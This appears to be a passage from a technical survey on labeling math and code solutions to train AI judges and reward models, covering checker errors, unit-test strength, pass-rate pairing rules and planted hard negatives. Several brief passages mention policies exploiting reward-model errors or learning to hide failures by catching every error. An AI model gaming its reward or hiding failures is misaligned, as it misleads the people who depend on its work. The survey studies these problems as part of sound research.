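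Labeling errors that cluster on one problem can be harmless. If the checker can't read the form of a problem's answer, it rejects every solution, and the problem is dropped because a pair needs one accepted and one rejected solution. A wrong reference answer is worse because it can reverse pairs. If the reference answer to the jacket problem were 68, the checker would accept solution A and reject solution B, and every such pair from the problem would be reversed. If this happened on 1 percent of problems, and each problem supplied one pair, 1 percent of the pairs would be reversed, more than four times the share in the example.

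Wrong answer keys can be far more common than that on very hard questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 expert-level physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

### Remedies and their costs

A team that runs two checkers has to decide what to do when they disagree. *Scaling Up RL* accepts a solution if either checker does, which reduces false rejects but lets through the false accepts of both. For pairs, a team can instead discard every solution on which the checkers disagree. With p = 0.2 and two independent checkers that each err 5 percent of the time in either direction, this raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 82 to 99 percent and discards 9.5 percent of the solutions. In practice the gain will be smaller because checkers make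 some of the same mistakes, and a wrong reference answer causes errors in both. The discarded solutions will also tend to have unusual answers, so the judge will train on fewer of those.

Another option is to run a rule-based checker first and have a language model recheck whatever it rejects. Huang and colleagues found that adding general-verifier in this way on the hardest of their four math sets raised the share of right answers accepted from 87.7 to 97.6 percent and lowered the share of accepted answers that were right from 98.8 to 98.0 percent. When they used a different small model as the second checker while training a policy, training took 25.7 percent longer and the policy's average score was 57.3 instead of 55.0. A fixed set of solutions needs the second check only once. The check may not be worthwhile for short numerical answers, because Aggarwal and colleagues found that a strong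 model-based checker mattered most when answers were hard to verify.

Neither arrangement fixes a wrong reference answer. For the science set in *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's researchers dropped every problem on which DeepSeek-R1's answer disagreed with the reference answer. They also removed problems that had no retrievable solution, and together the two filters cut the set from 274,000 problems to 25,000. Filtering by disagreement also removes problems that the model got wrong, which are often the hard ones needed to get mistakes from a strong policy. Having people review the disagreements would save those problems, but it takes experts' time.

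### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Even a checker that matches answers perfectly can label a badly reasoned solution correct, because it looks only at the final answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, took such solutions written by a small model and sorted them into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Another is an error that doesn't affect the answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value. A third is the "miracle step", where the right answer appears after a confused derivation that doesn't lead to it. The model may have memorized the answer. When Mang and colleagues had it answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83 percent of the problems with miracle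 steps, compared with 63 percent for the other types.

Many papers call these solutions false positives, but they count as false accepts only if "correct" means that the solution is sound, not just that the final answer is right. In that case, the label is false, and better answer matching won't fix it.

Solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning seem to be rare on easier problems and common on hard ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that on MATH500, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never judged the reasoning behind a right answer to be invalid. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that get the right answer by a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search. The rate of such shortcuts was 2.2 percent on common math problems, 28.3 percent on olympiad problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam.

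Those higher figures need some care. In one example, the problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The solution takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and finds primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory, but multiplying the primes proves that the answer is right, so a judge would not be wrong to approve it. Their automatic detector also missed 39 percent of the solutions that experts considered hacked, and its overall agreement rate implies that about a third of the solutions it flagged were clean according to the experts.

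Yeadon and colleagues looked for the first false statement in each solution, a standard closer to what a judge needs. Of 154 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that had right answers, 24 (16 percent) contained a genuine error. This count is uncertain because the physicists' verdicts on whether a solution contained an error matched those from a separate language-model review only 79 percent of the time, and the lead author settled 16 of the 24 cases.

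These solutions create pairs in which both arguments are flawed but only one reaches the right answer. Finding both flaws gives the judge no reason to prefer either solution, but it will earn the reward if it works out the answer itself and picks the solution that matches. The verdict reward therefore encourages the judge to focus on the final answer rather than the argument, and more so as problems get harder. Teams can at least remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them to require a full answer, to make guessing less likely to succeed. Grading the reasoning would be more thorough, but a person or another model would then have to supply the label.

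### Where answer matching stops

Some problems have no single answer to match, but a program can still test whether a given answer is correct. For example, a false theorem may have many counterexamples, and any of them is acceptable. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each theorem. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions by hand and found that 99 of the 101 accepted counterexamples were valid and 74 of the 76 rejected ones were invalid.

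Answer matching can't check a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion. It also can't check an open-ended derivation, which has to be judged on its argument. The usual substitute is a set of proofs graded by experts, which is much smaller and less consistent than a set labeled by a program. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) used one with about 3,000 training proofs. Its human graders were right an estimated 90.4 percent of the time, while the language model GPT-OSS-120B already matched their labels on 87.7 percent of the test proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues considered the labels too noisy to train a model that strong, and used them only to train a weaker one.

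Grades also have to be converted into labels, and the choice of cutoff can matter a great deal. On another set, Mahdavi and colleagues counted a proof as correct if it earned at least six of seven points. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five models, and a proof needed a score of at least 0.9 to pass. On analysis problems, models often averaged around 0.88, but far fewer of their proofs passed because many were almost correct. A small shift in the cutoff could give two such proofs different labels, turning an uninformative pair into an informative one.

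With formal proof checkers such as Lean, a program can again check solutions with certainty. The solver writes the proof in a formal language, and Lean verifies every step. But this shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. Labeling solutions written in ordinary prose also requires translating them, which can introduce more errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one system that translates answers into Lean and then tries to prove them; 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were right.

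## Labeling code by unit tests

Two correct programs for the same problem may share almost no lines, so a team has to check a program by running it rather than by comparing text. A unit test consists of an input and the output a correct program should produce. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes every test may still have bugs the tests missed.

### From a program to a pass rate

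In another invented problem, a program must read a list of one or more integers and print the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the list. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2, the answer is 6, from the stretch 4, 2.

A model's code might delete files or run forever, so teams run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. The checker extracts the code from the response, runs it on each test's input, and compares the output with the expected output. A program that passes 12 of 16 tests has a pass rate of 0.75.

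The pass rate counts all failures the same, whatever caused them. Of the four programs below, only the first has an algorithm that gives wrong answers.

| Program | What happens in the sandbox | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up all the positive numbers | Wrong output on most tests | Low |
| Adds up every stretch separately | Right output on short lists, timeout on long ones | Middling |
| Uses a fast, correct method but imports a package that the sandbox lacks | Crash on every test | 0 |
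| Uses a fast, correct method but prints "Answer: 6" instead of "6" | No match on any test | 0 |

The judge is given the code but not the sandbox. If a team pairs a working program with a sound one that failed only because of a package problem in the sandbox, the judge can match the label only by luck or by learning to penalize code that uses that package. Saving the error message with each failure lets a team find such cases, fix the sandbox and run the programs again.

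A timeout is harder to interpret. A list of 200,000 numbers has 20 billion stretches, so a programming contest would reject the second program as too slow. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30.0 percent of the wrong programs written by three language models failed for exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9 percent of those written by people. If slow programs count as incorrect, the judge should see the time limit and the largest allowed input.

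A program's running time also depends on the machine. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran programs on the same machines that were training a model. When they reran unchanged code, its speed ranking among human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. They moved the tests to separate machines. A pass-or-fail label with a generous time limit would change less often, but a program close to the limit could get either label.

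*GVS5H* (2026) describes two such faults in the widely used checker for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. The checker ran programs inside its own process, which broke one legitimate way of writing output, and it compared the output with a single stored answer even when a problem allowed several. Problems that allow several answers are common, and He et al. needed a special comparison function for 25.4 percent of theirs.

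### How many tests are enough

If a bug affects a fraction q of random inputs, the chance that m independent random tests all miss it is (1 − q)ᵐ. A bug that affects 5 percent of inputs goes undetected by 10 tests about 60 percent of the time and by 100 tests about 0.6 percent of the time.

Many bugs show up much more rarely. A common mistake on the stretch problem is to start with a best sum of 0 and replace it only when the program finds a larger one. The program then prints 0 for −3, −1, −2, although the right answer is −1, so a single test with that list catches the bug. But the program fails only when every number is negative. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, a random list of 20 numbers is all negative about once in a million times, so 100 such tests have a 0.01 percent chance of catching the bug.

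Averages therefore make random testing look better than it is. Suppose half of all buggy programs fail on 10 percent of random inputs, and the other half fail only on inputs that the generator never produces. The average failure rate is 5 percent, but even a million tests would catch only half of the programs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of leveling off in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 random tests caught 82.9 percent of wrong submissions. A language model that had analyzed people's right and wrong solutions designed 50 tests that caught 93.8 percent.

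Tests that catch most wrong programs can still miss some on most problems. On a more recent set with about 41 known wrong submissions per problem, Ma and colleagues found that 50 random tests caught 81.1 percent of the wrong submissions, but caught all of them on only 16.7 percent of the problems. The designed tests caught all of them on 32.6 percent.

Adding tests also brings diminishing returns. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) puts the results of known wrong programs in a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. The table's rank, or number of independent columns, gives a number of tests that is enough to tell all the known error patterns apart. More tests can still help if a new program has a bug that none of the known ones had.

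### How many accepted programs are wrong

He and colleagues measured how often a program that passes a set of tests is correct. They had three language models write programs for 1,253 contest problems and ran the programs on tests from two existing training sets, CodeContests and TACO, and from HardTests, which they built. They then compared the results with verdicts from the contest sites or their official tests. The table gives the percentage of passing programs that were correct, for two of the models.

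| Programs by | Difficulty | CodeContests | TACO | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Easiest problems | 92.6 | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Hardest problems | 10.8 | 17.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | Easiest problems | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| GPT-4o | Hardest problems | 57.7 | 63.3 | 82.4 |

As with answer matching, false accepts do the most damage where few solutions are correct. On the hardest problems, nearly nine in ten of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. A pair built from one of these and a rejected program would almost always contain two wrong programs.

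Some of these accepted programs give the right output too slowly. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced the CodeContests set, distinguished such "slow positives" from programs that give wrong output.

Newer benchmarks have weak tests too. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected 20 percent of the programs for medium problems and 40 percent of those for hard ones.

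These comparisons treat the contest sites' verdicts as correct, but the sites' tests also miss bugs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had OpenAI's Codex agent write tests for 106 AtCoder problems from each problem's statement and one accepted solution. These tests exposed bugs in 589 of 20,375 accepted human submissions, or 2.9 percent. Combining tests from five agents exposed bugs in 906, or 4.4 percent. The official tests were still slightly better overall at catching known wrong submissions.

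Weak tests can also pass wrong fixes to existing software. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Thirty leading AI systems had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. In one task, a database password had to be converted to text before use. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed.

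### When the tests are wrong

A stronger test suite may also reject correct programs. A language model that had seen the official fix wrote Yu and colleagues' new tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the team found new tests tied to details of that fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before counting. The 19.8 percent may still include some valid fixes.

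*Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives an example of a test that is too narrow. A program's help text left out an option. A fix added the option to the printed text, as the issue required, but failed because the only test checked whether a function returned the text instead of printing it.

Tests that a language model writes without supervision can be much worse. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), model-written checkers rejected 58 to 92 percent of correct solutions. The researchers then kept only the checkers that accepted some known-correct solutions. This left fewer checkers, but they rejected at most 5 percent of correct solutions and still rejected 83 to 100 percent of wrong ones.

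Other tests use inputs that the problem rules out. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that only 71.4 percent of the tests it examined from CodeContests satisfied the problems' constraints. A correct program may crash on the rest. With careful checks, generated tests can come close to matching the official judge's verdicts. Those in *AutoCode* (2025) accepted 1.3 percent of the programs the official judge rejected and rejected 1.2 percent of those it accepted.

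Cleaning an existing dataset can discard most of it. Chambon and colleagues reran human solutions to 12,275 CodeContests problems, added tests, and removed tests, solutions and problems whose results conflicted. This left 2,723 problems, or 22 percent.

### Two rules for turning pass rates into pairs

Once each program has a pass rate, a team has to decide which differences should make a pair. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, prefer program i to program j only if

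sᵢ > 0.8, sᵢ > sⱼ + 0.4, and sⱼ > 0,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two pass rates. They leave out programs with a pass rate of zero because many of these fail only through a small syntax error or a missing package. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, instead count a program as correct if it passes every test and as incorrect if it fails any.

Suppose five programs for one problem have pass rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. AceCoder's rule yields two pairs and CodeScaler's yields four. The table leaves out combinations that neither rule accepts.

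| Preferred program | Other program | AceCoder | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | No, the gap is only 0.1 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | No, the gap is exactly 0.4 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0 | No, the rule leaves out zeros | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes | No, both count as incorrect |

If the tests are right, both programs in AceCoder's second pair are wrong, though one is closer to correct. CodeScaler's rule never forms such a pair unless the tests miss a bug. It also includes the program at 0.9, which is probably the hardest of the four wrong programs to tell from the correct one. But it includes the program at zero too, which may fail only because a package is missing.

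Which rule is safer depends on the tests. Suppose each problem has 16 tests, and each test has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A correct program would then pass all 16 tests on only 72 percent of problems. On the other 28 percent, CodeScaler's rule would label every correct program incorrect. Those problems might yield no pairs, or pairs that rank a wrong program higher because it happens to pass the faulty test. Under AceCoder's rule, a correct program can fail three of the 16 tests and still count as the better one, so errors this rare would almost never disqualify it.

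The same tolerance lets real bugs through. If one of the 16 tests has a list of negative numbers, the program that starts from 0 fails only that test and has a pass rate of 0.94. AceCoder's rule can use it as the preferred program, while CodeScaler's can't.

### AceCoder's model-written tests

Zeng and colleagues needed a tolerant rule because a language model had written their tests. They collected about 124,000 Python questions and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as a clearly specified problem with about 20 tests. The model wrote the expected outputs without running any code, and many were wrong. A stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote a program for each problem, and the team deleted every test that this program failed. They also dropped problems with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 problems with an average of 15.9 tests each.

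The filter removes a test whenever the stronger model's program disagrees with it, even if the program is wrong. Suppose its program for the stretch problem starts from 0. It fails the correct test with −3, −1, −2, so the filter deletes the one test that would expose the same bug in other programs. Checking tests against several independent programs would make this less likely, though they might share the mistake.

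Zeng and colleagues next had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write 16 programs per problem. The pairing rule produced 307,509 pairs from 46,618 problems, and the other problems, nearly half of the total, yielded none. Zeng and colleagues trained scalar reward models on the pairs, and the smaller one started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

To see whether the filter helped, they trained a second reward model on unfiltered tests and had each model choose the best of 16 programs. Filtering raised the average score from 45.2 to 47.7 percent when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the programs, and from 56.6 to 57.6 percent when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did. The second gain is small, and it includes a 3-point drop on HumanEval-Plus, one of the benchmarks in the average.

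The next table gives the main best-of-N results, averaged over nine coding scores. The second column gives the score for the single program a model writes at temperature 0. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 programs passes the benchmark's tests.

| Programs by | Single program | Best of 64, 7B reward model | Best of 64, 32B reward model | Any of 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
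| Mistral-7B | 24.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.2 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter reward model closed 39 percent of the gap between the second and last columns for Mistral but only 11 percent for Qwen. Zeng and colleagues found larger gains where the sampled programs differed more in quality. Choosing among a good model's programs may also require noticing subtler bugs, and training on pairs with a gap of more than 0.4 gives the reward model little practice at that.

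Pairs from code tests seemed to teach reward models something that general preference data had not. When choosing among 16 programs written by Llama, Zeng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached 47.7 percent, compared with 42.5 for the best of three general-purpose reward models they tried. However, their model was less useful than the tests themselves as a reward for reinforcement learning. Training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base's average from 44.4 percent to 49.1 with the reward model and to 52.3 with the tests. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

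### CodeScaler's saved programs and strict labels

Zhu and colleagues started from DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems, each with at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these problems by reinforcement learning for 250 steps, sampling eight programs per problem. Training already executed every program to compute its reward, so labeling required no extra runs. Because the model writes better programs as it learns, the saved programs vary widely in quality. Zhu and colleagues discarded the first 100 steps and formed 52,574 pairs from the rest, to which they added some programs written for a different problem.

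Zhu and colleagues also trained a version of CodeScaler that counts programs with a pass rate above 0.7 as correct. AceCoder's rule is similar but has a higher cutoff and also requires a gap in pass rates. They then trained a new policy with each reward model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over eight attempts.

| Benchmark | Strict labels | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
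| LiveCodeBench | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| CodeContests | 33.9 | 35.0 |
| MBPP | 75.9 | 71.1 |
| CodeForces | 19.6 | 21.4 |
| Average | 38.6 | 37.9 |

Strict labels did better on average, but only because of MBPP, a set of short, basic tasks. On the three contest benchmarks, threshold labels averaged 0.8 points higher. When the reward models instead chose the best of eight programs, strict labels did better on all four benchmarks, but by less than a point each. Zhu and colleagues conclude that strict labels are better because a program with a high pass rate may still be wrong. Their argument is reasonable, but differences this small could easily come from chance.

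The quality of the tests may matter more. Zhu and colleagues built another reward model from programs saved while training on KodCode, where GPT-4o wrote both the tests and the solutions used to check them. They then used each reward model to train a policy on a third set of problems. The policy trained with the DeepCoder reward model scored 24.5 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 23.8 for the KodCode one. The gap was larger on CodeContests (30.8 against 28.2) and CodeForces (16.0 against 11.6). But DeepCoder and KodCode also contain different problems, so better tests may not explain the whole gain.

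He et al. came closer to isolating the effect of the tests. They trained Qwen3-4B twice by reinforcement learning on the same set of about 5,000 problems, changing only the tests. The model solved 38.5 percent of 105 LiveCodeBench problems before training, 37.0 percent after training with TACO's tests, and 39.4 percent after training with HardTests. The gap was wider with ten attempts per problem, when the model solved 57.1 percent after training with TACO's tests and 64.8 percent with HardTests. These results cover training a model to write code, but not training one to judge it.

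Zhu and colleagues also show how filtering synthetic tests by agreement can remove the hardest ones. In one problem from rStarCoder, a synthetic dataset, a program must count the ways to arrange a flowerbed, given n between 3 and 30. A test was kept only if most of 16 model-written programs gave the same output, and the remaining tests go no higher than n = 9. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that explores the arrangements one position at a time without reusing earlier results. It follows roughly 33,000 branches at n = 9 but more than 10¹⁷ at n = 30, so it passes every test but would not finish in a practical amount of time on the largest input.

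AceCoder and CodeScaler are both scalar reward models, so these results are only indirect evidence about judges that reason in text. Their training raises the preferred program's score relative to the other's. A pair with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3 can be useful for that because the first program is probably closer to correct. But the same pair gives a false label to a judge that has to name the correct program, since both programs fail some tests. Strict labels may therefore matter more for judges, but neither project tested this.

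### Tests that split tied programs

Neither rule pairs two programs that both pass every test, although one may have a bug. Adversarial test generation looks for inputs likely to make such a program fail.

Suppose program A for the stretch problem starts with a best sum of 0 and program B starts with the first number in the list. Both pass all 16 tests. A language model prompted to list likely mistakes suggests testing a list of only negative numbers. On −3, −1, −2, A prints 0 and B prints −1, so at least one of them is wrong. Several trusted solutions all print −1, so that becomes the expected output and A fails the test. A now passes 16 of 17 tests and B passes all 17, and CodeScaler's rule pairs them. AceCoder's rule still doesn't, because their pass rates differ by only 0.06.

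He and colleagues generated tests in a similar way. GPT-4o described flawed approaches to each problem, such as brute force, and wrote code to produce inputs that would make them fail or run out of time. Up to eight human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, adding these tests to the others raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 64.7 to 79.2 percent. The share of correct programs that the tests accepted fell only from 92.0 to 91.7 percent. Generating all the tests cost 23 cents per problem.

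Yu and colleagues first had a language model alter official fixes so that they were wrong but still passed the existing tests. Three language models then voted on whether each altered fix was wrong. The team generated new tests to reject the ones judged wrong.

A team without trusted solutions can still look for crashes. In *ACE*, Huang, Yu and Wei (2026) had one model write 16 programs and 16 test inputs per problem, without expected outputs. They favored inputs on which some programs crashed or timed out while others finished. They discarded inputs on which every program failed, because these were probably invalid. When they replaced the adversarial inputs with random ones, the trained model's score on CodeContests fell from 34.8 to 30.7 percent, though that model was learning to write programs and tests, not to judge.

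A program can finish without crashing and still be wrong. Program A never crashes on a list of negative numbers, so this method would miss its bug. Huang, Yu and Wei acknowledge that a policy could also learn to hide failures by catching every error.

Adversarial inputs tend to lie at the edge of what a problem allows, so some are invalid. The stretch problem doesn't allow an empty list, for example, but a generator that doesn't check its inputs might include one. Program A would print 0, while program B, the correct program, would crash trying to read the first number. If the test expects 0, program A passes and program B fails, so this test alone would reverse the preference pair.

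Xie and colleagues guarded against this with a program for each problem that checks whether an input is legal. Across their five agents, 1,094 accepted submissions failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 in which they confirmed a bug. Expected outputs need checking too. Codex's tests had flagged 729 submissions as wrong, but Xie and colleagues cleared 125 of these because most of a larger sample of accepted solutions agreed with them. Of the 125 cleared submissions, 123 came from a single problem.

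## Near misses and planted errors

After a program labels a problem's solutions, a team must choose which incorrect one to put in the pair. A hard negative is an incorrect solution that is difficult to tell from a correct one. A near miss is a hard negative that is correct except for one small, decisive error. Teams can look for hard negatives among sampled incorrect solutions or make them.

### Difficulty and the learning signal

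Under the GRPO formula, a judge learns nothing from a pair if its verdicts are all correct or all wrong. If a share s of the verdicts in a group are correct, the advantages across the group have an average absolute value of 2√(s(1 − s)). For eight verdicts, this is 1.00 with four correct, 0.66 with seven, and 0 with eight.

Scalar reward models, which supply much of the evidence on hard negatives, depend less on how difficult the pairs are. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a step-level reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Their loss for a correct and an incorrect step is −log σ(m), where m is the correct step's score minus the incorrect step's and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training pushes the two scores apart with a force proportional to σ(−m). With scores between 0 and 1, σ(−m) is 0.50 for a tie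 and 0.27 when the correct step scores 1 and the incorrect step scores 0, so even the easiest pair keeps more than half the force of a tie. Replacing obvious errors with hard ones should matter more for a judge trained on the verdict reward, because that judge gets no training signal from easy pairs.

Judges also meet hard negatives in use. Suppose a judge accepts every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones, and the user gets one of the accepted solutions. Agrawal and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows, the chance that this solution is right approaches

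p / (p + (1 − p)α),

where p is again the chance that a sampled solution is correct. At p = 0.2, the limit is 45 percent if the judge accepts 30 percent of wrong solutions and 71 percent if it accepts 10 percent. More samples can't raise the limit, so the judge has to get better at rejecting convincing mistakes.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes a way to target errors of medium difficulty. One model plants bugs, and another makes several attempts to fix each one. The first model receives 1 if the share of successful fixes falls within a middle band, −1 if the bug is invalid, a penalty if all the attempts succeed or all fail, and 0 otherwise. The project trained a policy to repair code, but a team could use a judge's verdicts in place of the repairs.

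Selecting pairs with mixed verdicts also concentrates uninformative ones, so a team should recheck the labels afterward.

### Selecting from sampled errors

Selection starts with mistakes that a model has made. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) looked for wrong solutions that were close to a correct one and that the model was highly confident in. They started with about 600,000 solutions and discarded those that were empty, clearly correct or hopelessly wrong, which left about 280,000. An automatic verifier scored solutions on six kinds of error, such as missing steps, contradictions between steps and wrong formulas. Lu and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs from the wrong solutions with middling total scores.

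In one of these pairs, John buys four notebooks at 3 dollars each, gets 10 percent off and pays with a 20-dollar bill. The wrong solution correctly calculates the discounted price as 10.80 dollars, but then subtracts the full price of 12 dollars from 20 and gives 8 dollars in change instead of 9.20. Only the last step is wrong, and a judge can find the error by comparing that step with the one before.

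Closeness is harder to measure when a problem can be solved correctly in several ways, because a sound step may not appear in the reference solution. For code, the pass rate is a poor measure of closeness. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that a program with a low pass rate may need only a few changes, like the one that printed "Answer: 6" instead of "6".

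A simpler rule is to choose a solution with the most common wrong answer. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to the jacket problem, and nine end in the right answer, 66, five in 68 and two in other numbers. A solution ending in 68 shows a mistake the model makes often. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, used a related idea to label the steps of a solution for a step-level reward model. They sampled four wrong answers from a model, which makes common ones likely to turn up. A step got a high reward if it raised the probability of the right answer more than it raised the probability of the wrong ones.

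Choosing the most common wrong answer backfires when the answer key is wrong, because the most common "wrong" answer may be the right one. A team can drop problems on which a rejected answer is more common than the accepted one, but it will also lose some hard problems whose answer keys are correct.

### Planting an error with a small edit

Editing gives a team more control over the error. It takes a correct solution, changes one thing, and checks that the result is wrong. Here is a correct program for the stretch problem:

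```
best = current = numbers[0]
for x in numbers[1:]:
    if current > 0:
        current = current + x
    else:
        current = x
    if current > best:
        best = current
print(best)
```

The variable `current` holds the largest sum of any stretch that ends at the latest number. If it is positive, the program extends that stretch. Otherwise, it starts a new one.

Changing `current > 0` to `current >= 0` looks like a typical bug but has no effect. The two versions differ only when `current` is 0, and adding 0 to x gives x. The edited program is still correct, so a pair that labeled it as incorrect would be uninformative.

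Changing `current > 0` to `current > 1` creates a bug. On the list 3, −5, 4, 2, the edited program still prints the right answer, 6. On the list 1, 4, it drops the 1, because 1 is not greater than 1, and prints 4 instead of 5. The failed test confirms that this program is a near miss.

If the tests contained only long lists of large numbers, `current` would rarely be exactly 1 and the edited program might pass them all. The team would then lose a good hard negative but wouldn't create a false label, because it calls an edited program wrong only if the program fails a test. However, the check favors bugs that are easy to expose.

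*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) applies this method to all 974 problems in MBPP. The researchers changed each reference solution in one place by swapping an operator, shifting a number by one or dropping a condition. They kept an edited program only if it failed at least one hidden test and the original passed them all. Their reinforcement learning set has 11,076 items, half buggy and half correct, from 545 problems, so each problem has about ten buggy versions on average.

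The model trained on this set reads one program at a time and either calls it correct or gives an input that makes the program fail. It is a kind of judge, though its reward depends partly on finding a valid input. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct recognized 62 percent of the buggy programs and 71 percent of the correct ones, so errors in a single place were hard for a model of this size. To balance the set, the researchers included each correct program once for every buggy version of it. A model could memorize the repeated programs, which would raise its reward in training but not help on new problems.

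Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, used planted bugs to train a judge that compares two responses. Of their roughly 72,000 training pairs, 8,000 came from a dataset whose makers had a model insert bugs into working code and then removed comments that pointed to the errors. Their best judge for code, with 32 billion parameters, picked the better response in 74.1 percent of the code pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests sensitivity to subtle differences. The best earlier model reached 63 percent. Because the planted bugs were a small share of the training pairs, this result is little evidence of how much they helped.

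An editor who plants an error in a written math solution also has to carry the change through to the final answer. In the correct jacket solution, 80 × 0.75 = 60 and 60 × 1.10 = 66. If the editor changes only 1.10 to 0.90, the solution contains a false equation but still ends in 66, so answer matching will accept it. Carrying the change through gives 60 × 0.90 = 54. Lee and colleagues changed signs and operators only as a fallback, on easy problems where the model kept giving the right answer.

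Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, used small edits to build a benchmark of AI agents' work with software tools. They took some of the best-scoring records and changed the agent's text, but left the tool calls and results alone. They kept a pair only if a language model confirmed which record was better. This check helps prevent wrong labels, but it also discards errors too subtle for that model to detect.

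### Training a model to write convincing errors

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to write plausible wrong solutions. They first trained a scalar reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions. They then gave the writer the following rewards, where q is the reward model's score, c is a language model's rating of the reasoning, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights:

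| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proper format, wrong answer | 1 + λ₁q + λ₂c |
| Proper format, right answer | λ₂c |
| Improper format | −1 |

Without the format rule, the writer could have a solution marked wrong by leaving out the boxed result. Di and colleagues also rounded q to a few levels so that the writer couldn't exploit tiny differences in the score. To test each part of the reward, they used the wrong solutions to train a policy and measured its average score on five math benchmarks. The average rose from 33.3 percent before training to 34.5 with the full reward, but fell to 32.3 without rounding and to 27.0 when the writer's reward no longer required a wrong answer.

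The reward model gave the writer's wrong solutions much higher scores than ordinary wrong ones. In one example, it scored the writer's wrong solution at 3.34, a correct solution at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one at −3.13. The writer's errors were mostly false facts or misapplied theorems, while ordinary wrong solutions more often contained faulty reasoning.

The reward model ranked 98.9 percent of 14,181 ordinary pairs correctly. A judge with that accuracy on every pair would give mixed verdicts in a group of eight only about 9 percent of the time. The 98.9 percent figure may overstate the reward model's accuracy, since the model scored 81.4 percent on pairs from MATH500.

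Di and colleagues used their pairs to train policies, and a judge trained on them might learn to rely on something other than correctness. The right solutions came from the policy and the wrong ones from the special writer, so style could again reveal the label. A judge could even learn to distrust solutions that look especially convincing. The writer sometimes produces right solutions too, and pairing those with its wrong ones would be fairer, but there might not be enough of them.

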